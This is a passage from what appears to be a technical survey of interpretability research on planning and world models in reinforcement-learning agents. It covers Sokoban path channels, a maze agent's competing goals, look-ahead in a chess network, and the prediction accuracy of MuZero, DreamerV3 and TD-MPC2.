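Editing the routes is a stronger test. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long path for the agent to walk to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long path for pushing one box to a target. They rotated and reflected each level to get 200 of each type. Without an edit, the agent takes the short path.

They steered the agent by adding the probe's vectors to its latent state, using the vector for "never" at squares on the short path and a vector for the required direction at the first square of the long path. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length. The table shows average success rates in percent for five sets of vectors, with standard deviations for the random ones.

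| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors did better in every case, but the random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, the random vectors' success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five random sets must have succeeded in more than 60% of levels. Random vectors may work this often because each level has only two sensible paths, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one is likely to send it along the other. The clearest result is for the box's path in layer 3, where random vectors almost never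 worked.

The researchers also had to keep repeating the edit, adding the "never" vectors at every step and the direction vector until the agent had stepped onto the square or pushed the box off it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent would stick to a new route after a single change. But they specified only the first square of the long path, and the agent had to work out the rest. In their examples, the probes' arrows after an edit showed the whole long path, including squares they had not edited.

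The first section's test for representation is harder to apply here, because a plan is about the agent's own future actions and nothing in the world corresponds to it that could be changed. The closest equivalent is to edit the plan and check whether the agent carries out the edited version, and this agent usually did.

### Channels that store the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained agent of the same design and could read its plans without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. In many channels, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box from there in one particular direction, such as right. In others, it means that the agent itself will move from there in one particular direction. The researchers call both kinds path channels, which make up 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers. The other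 37 hold the next action, the positions of objects, or nothing that the researchers could identify.

The network also has separate channels for the near and distant future. If two boxes have to pass over the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done.

To test their labels, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the previous observation. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The agent's success therefore depends a good deal on remembering the plan from step to step.

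At 10,000 moments in ordinary levels, they also tried to make the agent take a different next action that they had chosen. The table shows how often it did.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| channels for the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| channels for box and agent movements | 88.1% |
| channels for box movements only | 86.3% |
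| channels for agent movements only | 53.2% |
| probe direction for box movements | 82.5% |
| probe direction for agent movements | 20.7% |

The top two rows are unsurprising because these channels lie just before the output, and the network needs them to produce any action. The rows for movements are more informative because these channels describe a whole route. The channels for agent movements may score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Editing them still worked much better than editing along the corresponding probe direction. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes also giving weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

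This experiment addresses some weaknesses in the one by Bush and colleagues, since it used ordinary levels and measured the effect on a single action. However, it doesn't show that the agent would follow a new route to the end. The two experiments support each other, but neither shows a single edit redirecting the agent for a whole ordinary level.

### How the network builds a route

Because the plan is visible in single channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the network's weights construct it. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square.

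Some kernels start a route by raising the values in the path channels next to boxes and targets. Others, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen it. In the channel for pushing right, for example, a high value at one square raises the value at the next square to the right. Similar kernels work backward from the targets. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn, mostly when it can't go straight.

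Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension kernels spread these back along a route just as they spread positive ones, so a route that runs into a wall gradually disappears and another can replace it. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels inhibit each other until only one route remains active. When the researchers removed the kernels that cause this inhibition in a level with two equally good routes, both routes remained active.

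They also used this account to help the agent solve a larger level. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where routes are fairly short. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 kept longer routes stable and enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of extension and inhibition kernels in four other agents they trained independently.

The extension kernels encode which square a push in each direction leads to, so they amount to part of a world model. The network was never explicitly trained to predict this. Unlike the networks in MuZero or Dreamer, the kernels don't predict a complete next state or a reward.

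### A maze agent with two goals

A latent state can also contain a goal, including one the designers never intended. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right.

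The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two split, always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for path length. They conclude that the agent has at least two goals and that its surroundings influence which one it follows.

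About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were highly active at the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the point where the paths split. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, but they must carry other information too.

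The researchers could often steer the agent towards a chosen square by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. They set the number at that location in one cheese channel to a large positive value. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one cheese channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

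The size of the edit, 5.5, came from trying a range of values on one maze and may be larger than real cheese would produce. The replacement experiment used only values from real mazes.

The researchers then steered the whole layer with a "cheese vector", which they computed by subtracting the layer's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. The researchers could apply both effective edits together.

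These results suggest that when this agent walks past the cheese, it may still have registered where the cheese is. When the researchers replaced the contents of the cheese channels with those from a maze where the cheese was far from the top right, the agent ignored the new location, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

### Goal codes and transplanted memories

An earlier experiment redirected a navigating agent by changing its goal internally. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to track position. Some of its units became active at regularly spaced locations, like grid cells in the brains of mammals. An agent used this network's output and a stored code for the goal's location to find its way. When the researchers replaced the stored code with the code for a different location,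 the agent went there instead. Because the network was explicitly trained to track position, the experiment doesn't show that a position code like this would develop from reward alone.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house. The agents knew only the location of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start. Their recurrent memory had no built-in map-like layout, and they learned only from reward for getting closer to the goal and reaching it.

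The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Their path efficiency, which compares the length of a successful path with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. They mostly felt their way along walls. Performance improved as their memory was allowed to include more past steps, up to about 1,000. With only the current step, the agents almost never succeeded.

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers waited until one agent had reached its goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent that had to make the same journey. The second agent was 85.0% efficient. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes cut across areas that the first had never visited. The memory was equally helpful for the journey back.

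The gain of about 22 points overstates what the memory contributed, because the second agent attempted only journeys that the first had completed. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that had been moved along the same path. The trained memory improved efficiency by 13 points over both.

The transplant differs from activation patching because the researchers trained the second agent to use the memories it received. The second agent therefore acts as a very capable probe. It shows that the memory contains enough information for taking shortcuts, but not that the first agent would have taken them. The evidence that the first agent uses its memory comes from the experiment that shortened that memory, which doesn't show which contents matter.

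The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a map of the house from the agent's memory. Its maps overlapped with the true map by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it used an untrained network's memory. For agents with a depth camera, the untrained memory gave slightly higher overlap (42.9% compared with 40.1%), but the trained memory did better on another measure. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents build maps when they have no easier way to do the task, and an agent that can see may have an easier way.

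### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero looks ahead to the opponent's reply and the move after that. The full program also uses a tree search, which the researchers switched off to study the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate vector for each square of the board.

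They started with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning move and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve these. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice but barely affected the weaker version's. They then replaced the network's vector for one square on the original board with its vector for that square on the changed board.

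Patching the square where the third move would land (the player's second move, after the opponent's reply) had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

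The researchers also found that one attention head in layer 12 often passes this information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that connection to zero, one of roughly 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy.

These results apply to carefully selected positions. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, typically because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more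 than one line of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

The network also differs from the Sokoban agents in that it learned to imitate the results of looking ahead. Like MuZero's policy network, it learned to match the visit counts of a tree search, but this search used the rules of chess instead of a learned world model.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed that the network can find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. They applied the network's final move-choosing step to its earlier layers to see which move each layer would have chosen. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

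The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles, so a lack of look-ahead does not explain its failures. Patching, removing attention connections and probing gave much the same pattern as in the solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3%. Yet in 97.0% of them, the network's own value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose.

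Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favoured safe play too strongly. When they steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The information from look-ahead therefore raised the probability of the right move in these puzzles, but other influences determined which move the network chose.

### Does this count as planning?

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning doesn't require an explicit world model. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly. The Sokoban experiments provide good evidence that the agent forms routes and that these routes influence its actions. The evidence that it evaluates the routes is weaker, and Bush and colleagues mainly offer examples in which the agent abandoned a poor one.

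Taufeeque and colleagues describe how the network drops a blocked route, with negative values spreading back from the obstacle and erasing it. Unlike MuZero, the network doesn't seem to compare routes by their expected return. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually chooses the shorter route because the kernels finish connecting it sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

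They still regard the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Calling this planning seems reasonable, because the agent works out a route before following it and can reject one that is blocked. But this ability is narrower than comparing the value of any set of options, and it relies on kernels suited to moving things around a board.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond boards and mazes. The Sokoban and maze networks preserve the layout of the image, and the chess network has a vector for each square. This spatial layout makes a plan or a goal easy to find and edit, and may make it easier to learn. Allchin's recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and have no such layout, responded much less reliably to edits. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence and in a simplified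 version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2025) looked for planning in recurrent agents that searched for food in a large, partly visible world with predators and food that ran out. The agents had no world model, but they still behaved in structured ways that resembled planning. The paper analysed the agents' behaviour together with their network activity, which doesn't show whether a plan in the latent state guides their behaviour.

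## Do agents that plan with a world model depend on its predictions being right?

A wrong prediction can lead a planning agent directly to a wrong action. Yet several planning agents perform well even though their latent dynamics soon drift from what really happens. This is possible if the errors don't change which action looks best, or if the policy and value estimate are good enough that the planner needs only short predictions.

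### MuZero and value equivalence

Much of the early evidence comes from MuZero, whose training never compares a predicted latent state with an encoded one. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted an episode's latent states twice, once by encoding every observation and once by encoding only the first and predicting the later states with the latent dynamics. The two paths did not overlap, and the predicted states repeatedly lay in a completely different region of the latent space.

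This need not be a defect. Grimm and colleagues argue that a model only has to give the right results in the calculations a planner will make with it. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the basic calculation is the Bellman update:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here the policy π chooses the action a, and the model predicts the reward and the next state s′. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same updates as the environment for every policy π and function v in a chosen set. The predicted next state can be wrong as long as it has the right value.

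Suppose a model of the ball game always predicts the ball's distance from the middle correctly but puts the ball on the wrong side. When the ball is 20 columns to the left, the model predicts that a push to the right will put it 19 columns to the right of the middle. The best achievable value is the same at equal distances on either side, so with γ = 0.9 a push to the right still gets the correct value of 0.135, and a push to the left the correct value of 0.109. An agent that looks one push ahead and has accurate values will play perfectly, even though its model is wrong about the ball's position after every push.

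The error becomes apparent in longer plans. For two pushes to the right, the model predicts a final distance of 20 columns instead of 18, and a value of 0.109 instead of 0.135. The best two-push plan in this model is to push right and then left. An agent that plans again after the first push still moves the ball in the correct direction, but one that carries out both pushes returns the ball to where it started.

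In Grimm and colleagues' terms, the model is equivalent for the best achievable values but not for the values of always pushing right. They show that requiring equivalence for each additional independent policy or function can rule out more models. In a task with N states and A actions, requiring it for N linearly independent functions and A suitably chosen policies leaves only the true transition probabilities.

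Training a model purely for accuracy has the opposite problem. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such a model may represent aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to maximize the likelihood of its next-step predictions in the hope of improving the agent's performance. In the paper's experiments, higher likelihood did not always come with better performance. A model can be accurate on average but inaccurate in the few situations that decide the task, or accurate in those situations and poor elsewhere. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the proposed remedies and describes a lack of correlation between predictive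 accuracy and the quality of actions as a common finding.

### How much MuZero gains from search

If an agent barely needs its planner, errors in the planner's predictions will do little harm. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much MuZero needs its search in eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and simulated robots, with ten seeds for each.

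MuZero uses search to choose actions during training, to compute the targets that its policy network learns from, and to choose actions after training. The researchers switched these uses on separately. On the scale in the table, a randomly initialised policy scores 0% and the full agent 100%.

| Where the agent used full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| nowhere (one-step lookahead for the learning targets) | 46.7% |
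| learning targets | 68.5% |
| actions during training | 66.7% |
| learning targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| all of these and actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search thus came through training. In a separate test on seven of the tasks, turning search off in fully trained agents lowered performance by only 7.4 percentage points. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm.

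Replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors, typically raised the score by only about 2 points across the tasks. In Ms. Pacman, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations per move, but the simulator also gave the agent access to hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. With the learned model, 625 simulations per move lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the usual number. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors may have accumulated in the deeper search.

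Perfect predictions did not guarantee good performance. When the researchers switched to breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn instead of favouring those the policy prior recommends, performance collapsed even with the real simulator. The simulator's transitions were correct, so the learned values had to be at fault. The value network was probably least accurate for states that the agent's own policy rarely reaches, and breadth-first search visits many of them.

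### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He and colleagues measured the model's errors directly in 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the discounted rewards it really earns with the rewards r̂ that the model predicts:

error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |, with k from 0 to h − 1

MuZero's short-horizon predictions were almost exact for the agent's own behaviour, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). Its model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its training data.

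The researchers then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

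He and colleagues tested how well the model could guide a search by itself. They gave every action the same prior probability, and they replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model so that a good value estimate couldn't make up for a bad prediction. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It partly worked in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the real dynamics.

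With the policy prior restored, enough search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though again by much less than with the real dynamics. In Breakout it never did better than the policy. The researchers also checked the paths the search explored in Cart Pole and found that the model's errors were smaller on paths chosen with the policy prior than on those chosen without it. So besides saving time, the prior keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly reliable.

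### Do the errors cancel?

In the earlier example of an agent choosing between left and right, a model could overrate both directions equally and the agent could still choose correctly. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined how errors behave in MuZero's search in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained agents on Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, with a decoder that turned latent states back into images. In the board games, the decoded predictions stayed accurate for several moves and then blurred. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred or disappeared sooner.

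MuZero's search averages the values of the states it predicts after each action. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 successive predictions gave much smaller errors than using one, probably because values that were too high offset others that were too low. In the same example, where left is worth 0.4 and right 0.5, suppose each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. An agent that makes one prediction for each direction will wrongly go left 36% of the time, but one that averages 25 predictions for each will do so only 4% of the time.

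In Pong, averaging made little difference. The errors stayed within a narrow range and seemed to lie consistently on one side of the correct value. Such errors cancel when actions are compared if they are the same for every action, but Guei and colleagues did not check this. They also took the value network's output for real observations as the correct value, so their measurements leave out mistakes in the value network.

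The effect of a larger search also varied between games. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. This fits the original results of Schrittwieser and colleagues. In Go, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules, even when both had 10 seconds per move instead of the about 0.1 seconds used in training. MuZero's predictions there were good enough for searches far larger than those it had trained with. In Atari games, the benefit of search levelled off at about 100 simulations.

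### Latent rollout consistency

All these measurements concern predicted rewards and values. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a stricter standard that doesn't depend on the task. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions once the encoder has seen enough observations:

F(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁

zₜ = z′ₜ′ only if sₜ = s′ₜ′

The first condition requires the latent dynamics F to predict exactly the latent state that the encoder computes from the next observation. The second condition requires different environment states to have different latent states, where z′ and s′ belong to any other moment or episode. The model that puts the ball on the wrong side violates the first condition, although it is value equivalent for the best achievable values.

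To measure how closely a model meets the first condition, the researchers encode the start of an episode, feed the recorded actions into the latent dynamics for H steps, and compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the encoded one:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

They call this latent rollout consistency and report it as a percentage. A collapsed encoder could also score well, so they use probes to check whether the latent state contains the objects' positions and velocities.

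One study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole) and moving a two-link arm to a target (Reacher). For each task, four seeds were trained on images and four on the true physical state. When trained on images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their rollouts were poor. On CartPole, the consistency of TD-MPC2's rollouts after 10 steps was 29.6% when trained on images and 97.4% when trained on the physical state. Consistency was measured with random actions, but the mismatch between reward and consistency remained when each agent's own controller chose the actions.

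Reward and consistency after 30 steps also had no detectable relationship in a single large TD-MPC2 model, which its developers had trained on 30 tasks with physical states as input (rank correlation across tasks −0.11, p = 0.56). In several walking tasks, the model earned close to the maximum reward even though its consistency was close to zero.

These results are less surprising given how the agents choose actions and what the metric measures. DreamerV3's actor doesn't use the latent dynamics' forecasts when it acts, and TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, so poor predictions 30 steps ahead are weak evidence about the ones its planner uses. Latent rollout consistency also counts errors in every part of the latent state, including parts that may not affect the choice of action.

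A planner depends on its predictions being right when it has nothing else to guide its actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with a planner that controlled CartPole using the real simulator as its model. When they added noise to the simulated transitions, reward and consistency both fell, although probes could still recover the physical state perfectly. When they instead added noise to the encoder and kept the transitions exact, reward could stay high even when consistency fell sharply.

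### Planning without the reward, value and policy heads

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how much TD-MPC2 relies on its reward predictor, value predictor and policy by removing all three and planning with only the frozen encoder and latent dynamics.

The planner still needed a way to score action sequences. The researchers trained a probe to read the physical state from the latent state, and scored each sequence by how far the decoded states were from the goal, such as an upright pole at rest:

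C = Σₖ Σⱼ wⱼ ( p(ẑₖ)ⱼ − s*ⱼ )²

Here p is the probe, s* is the goal, and wⱼ is the weight on physical quantity j. The experiments used planning horizons from 1 to 75 steps, with three seeds for each kind of agent.

The complete agents scored about 900 out of 1,000 on the two swing-up tasks. Without the heads, agents trained on the physical state matched that score once they planned at least 20 to 50 steps ahead. Those trained on images reached only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole, where their consistency was close to zero. On Reacher, where planning one step ahead is enough, both kinds of agent did well without the heads.

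The encoder and the latent dynamics were the same before and after the removal, so they can't explain the difference. The complete agent's good decisions must have depended on something the heads supplied. The agents trained on the physical state succeeded, which shows that the replacement planner could solve the tasks when the predictions were good.

The heads can help without correcting any prediction. The complete agent needs only three steps of latent dynamics because it has the value predictor, whereas without it the planner has to predict the whole swing-up, and errors build up over dozens of steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads make up for errors within the first three steps or just make the later steps unnecessary. The probe may also have contributed to the drop, since it could misread predicted latent states that differ from those it was trained on.

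In the comparison described earlier, TD-MPC2 scored much better with its planner than with its policy alone, so the policy doesn't account for all of its performance. Its short predictions, combined with the value predictor, seem to improve many of its decisions.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the heads may contain predictive information of their own. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how this could happen. They hold an agent's learned values fixed and adjust a candidate model of the environment until the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

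Q(s, a, g) = E[ r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g) ]

Here g is a goal, V is the value of a state for that goal, and the candidate model supplies s′. Several models may fit the values for a single goal. In a maze with one rewarded square, for example, the values depend only on the distance to that square, so two equally distant positions have the same value. Values for further goals distinguish them. In a grid of four rooms, one goal with a suitable reward was enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when movement was deterministic. It took four goals with random wind and 20 with random teleporting. This shows that values can encode dynamics, but each TD-MPC2 agent in the head-removal experiment had trained on a single task, so its value predictor may contain much less information about them.

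### Missing velocities and scrambled states

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider investigated why agents trained on images predict so poorly. Their probes of the latent states were accurate for positions but less accurate for velocities, which a single image doesn't show. So they trained new CartPole agents that received the true velocities along with each image. During a rollout, the latent dynamics had to predict any further changes in velocity. In the table, a velocity error of 100% equals the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

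| Agent trained on images | Velocity error, without and with true velocities | Consistency after 10 steps, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 11.5%, 1.9% | 29.6%, 80.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 10.2%, 1.3% | 96.7%, 99.6% |
| DreamerV3 | 9.5%, 8.1% | 63.8%, 37.9% |

TD-MPC2's predictions improved greatly but its reward hardly changed, which suggests that prediction errors had not been limiting its reward. DreamerV3 did not benefit, perhaps because its posterior received the velocities but its prior did not.

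LeWorldModel has no heads to fall back on. The researchers controlled it with a decoded-state score like the one they used for TD-MPC2, because it worked better than the original latent-space distance. Its reward rose only from 151 to 178, compared with 757 when trained on the physical state. Its 10-step predictions were already good, but a swing-up takes more than 30 steps.

Another experiment tested whether missing information was the whole problem. The researchers passed CartPole's physical state through a fixed network of up to three layers before the encoder received it. The network was invertible, so its output kept all the information in the original state, but in a form that was harder to use. As the researchers added layers, LeWorldModel's consistency and reward both fell, and it solved the task only with zero or one layer. A model can therefore fail to learn usable dynamics even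 when the observations contain everything the agent needs.

Accurate rollouts don't guarantee success either. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model to predict many steps ahead, without using reward. Averaged over the same three environments, its consistency after one second was 96% to 98%, depending on the version, compared with 15.5% for TD-MPC2. The better version scored 826 on the pendulum and 895 on Reacher, but only 232 on CartPole, where TD-MPC2 scored 894. The two agents differ in their training data and in how they score plans, so the comparison doesn't show why their scores differ.

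### Prediction error across model sizes

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a strong relationship between prediction error and return, whereas Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had found none. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot must run. For each model, Vakalis rolled the latent dynamics forward under a set of actions, used linear probes to read task quantities from the predicted latent state, and compared them with their actual values after the same actions.

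Across the five models, those with larger errors on the task quantities earned lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The error in predicting reward stayed between 0.03 and 0.09 for all five. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, was among the best at predicting reward, but it had the largest error on the task quantities and its return collapsed. Monitoring only the reward predictor would not have warned a developer of this collapse.

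With five models, a correlation of −0.90 means the two rankings were one swap of neighbours away from being exact opposites. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. The five models also share a training recipe, and a larger model has a different policy and value predictor as well as different latent dynamics. The change in the policy or the value predictor could have caused the fall in return.

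The correlations of −0.11 and −0.90 are compatible because they measure different relationships. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared one model's results across 30 tasks, and tasks differ in how much they require accurate prediction. Suppose one model scores 950 on a walking task with an error of 0.8 and 940 on a balancing task with an error of 0.2. A worse model scores 930 on walking with an error of 0.9 and 900 on balancing with an error of 0.3. Within each task, the larger error goes with the lower score. But the first model's results on the two tasks, taken alone, would suggest that the error hardly matters.

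The two studies also measured different errors. Latent rollout consistency measures error across the whole latent state, 30 steps ahead in this comparison, while Vakalis measured error in selected task quantities over as many steps as the planner predicts. The errors Vakalis measured are more likely to affect a decision, but one task and five related models are too few to show how closely return depends on such errors in general.

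### Predicting the effect of an action

Vakalis then trained LeWorldModel on Cheetah three times without any reward and applied the same measure. The average error was 0.384, less than half the 0.840 of a TD-MPC2 model trained on the task. Training on reward therefore did not ensure better predictions of the task quantities, though the two models differ in many other ways, including what they observe.

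LeWorldModel did much worse on a second test, which measured how well it predicts the difference an action makes. Vakalis repeatedly started the simulator from the same state, applied different actions for five steps, and recorded how they changed the robot's torso speed. The latent dynamics then predicted the same actions' outcomes, and a fixed probe read the speed from the predicted latent states. To avoid mistaking a failure of the probe for a failure of the latent dynamics, Vakalis first checked that the probe could read the current speed and could detect the actions' effects in latent states encoded from the real outcomes.

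The table gives R² for this experiment and two variations. PreJEPA predicts the output of a frozen, pretrained image encoder, and Finger Spin is a task where a robot finger spins an object. In the last two columns, a negative score means the predictions are worse than assuming the actions have no effect.

| Task and model | Current quantity | Effects, from real outcomes | Effects, from predicted outcomes |
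|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | passed the check | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29, 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel thus encoded the robot's speed but badly mispredicted how actions would change it. It probably did well on the earlier measure because the robot's speed after five steps depends mostly on its starting speed. A model can therefore predict that speed well while getting the small differences that actions make wrong.

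For example, suppose one action leads to a speed of 5.2 and another to 5.0, but the model predicts 5.0 for the first and 5.2 for the second. Each prediction is off by only about 4%. But the predicted difference is −0.2 instead of +0.2, so the R² for the difference is 1 − 0.4²/0.2² = −3. A planner using these predictions to make the robot run faster would choose the slower action.

The latent dynamics did respond to the actions. The predicted change in the full latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change (cosine similarity 0.85 to 0.89). But the part of the change that the probe decoded as speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A general measure of latent error could therefore miss a failure in the one quantity that matters for the task.

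The severity of the failure varied by model, task and seed. PreJEPA predicted almost no effect instead of a wrong one, and only one of the three Finger Spin runs scored below zero. In all 11 runs, though, the probe was less accurate on predicted outcomes than on real ones. The Cheetah result for LeWorldModel comes from a weak probe that explained at most a fifth of the variation in the effects even with real outcomes.

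Vakalis did not test whether these errors made a planner choose worse actions. That would depend on how close the options were, as in the left-or-right example.

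## What does an actor trained in imagination take from its latent state?

MuZero and TD-MPC2 compute new predictions before every action, but Dreamer's actor chooses each action from the current latent state alone. The actor can therefore fail to use accurate task information in its world model, or play well even when the world model predicts badly, and recent experiments have found both cases.

### Memory in a small part of DreamerV3

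The edits by Yao and colleagues suggest that DreamerV3 carries information from earlier steps mostly in its memory h. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) searched for the weights that store memories and act on them, using differentiable circuit extraction, which learns a mask over the network's weights. Subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full task performance.

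The intact agent may also use other weights, and a mask can even create an ability that the intact agent lacks. Suppose a policy's log-odds of going right are 2d − 2d, where d is again the door's side. The two terms cancel, so the agent goes right half the time wherever the door is. A mask that removes the second term leaves 2d, and the agent then tends to go toward the door.

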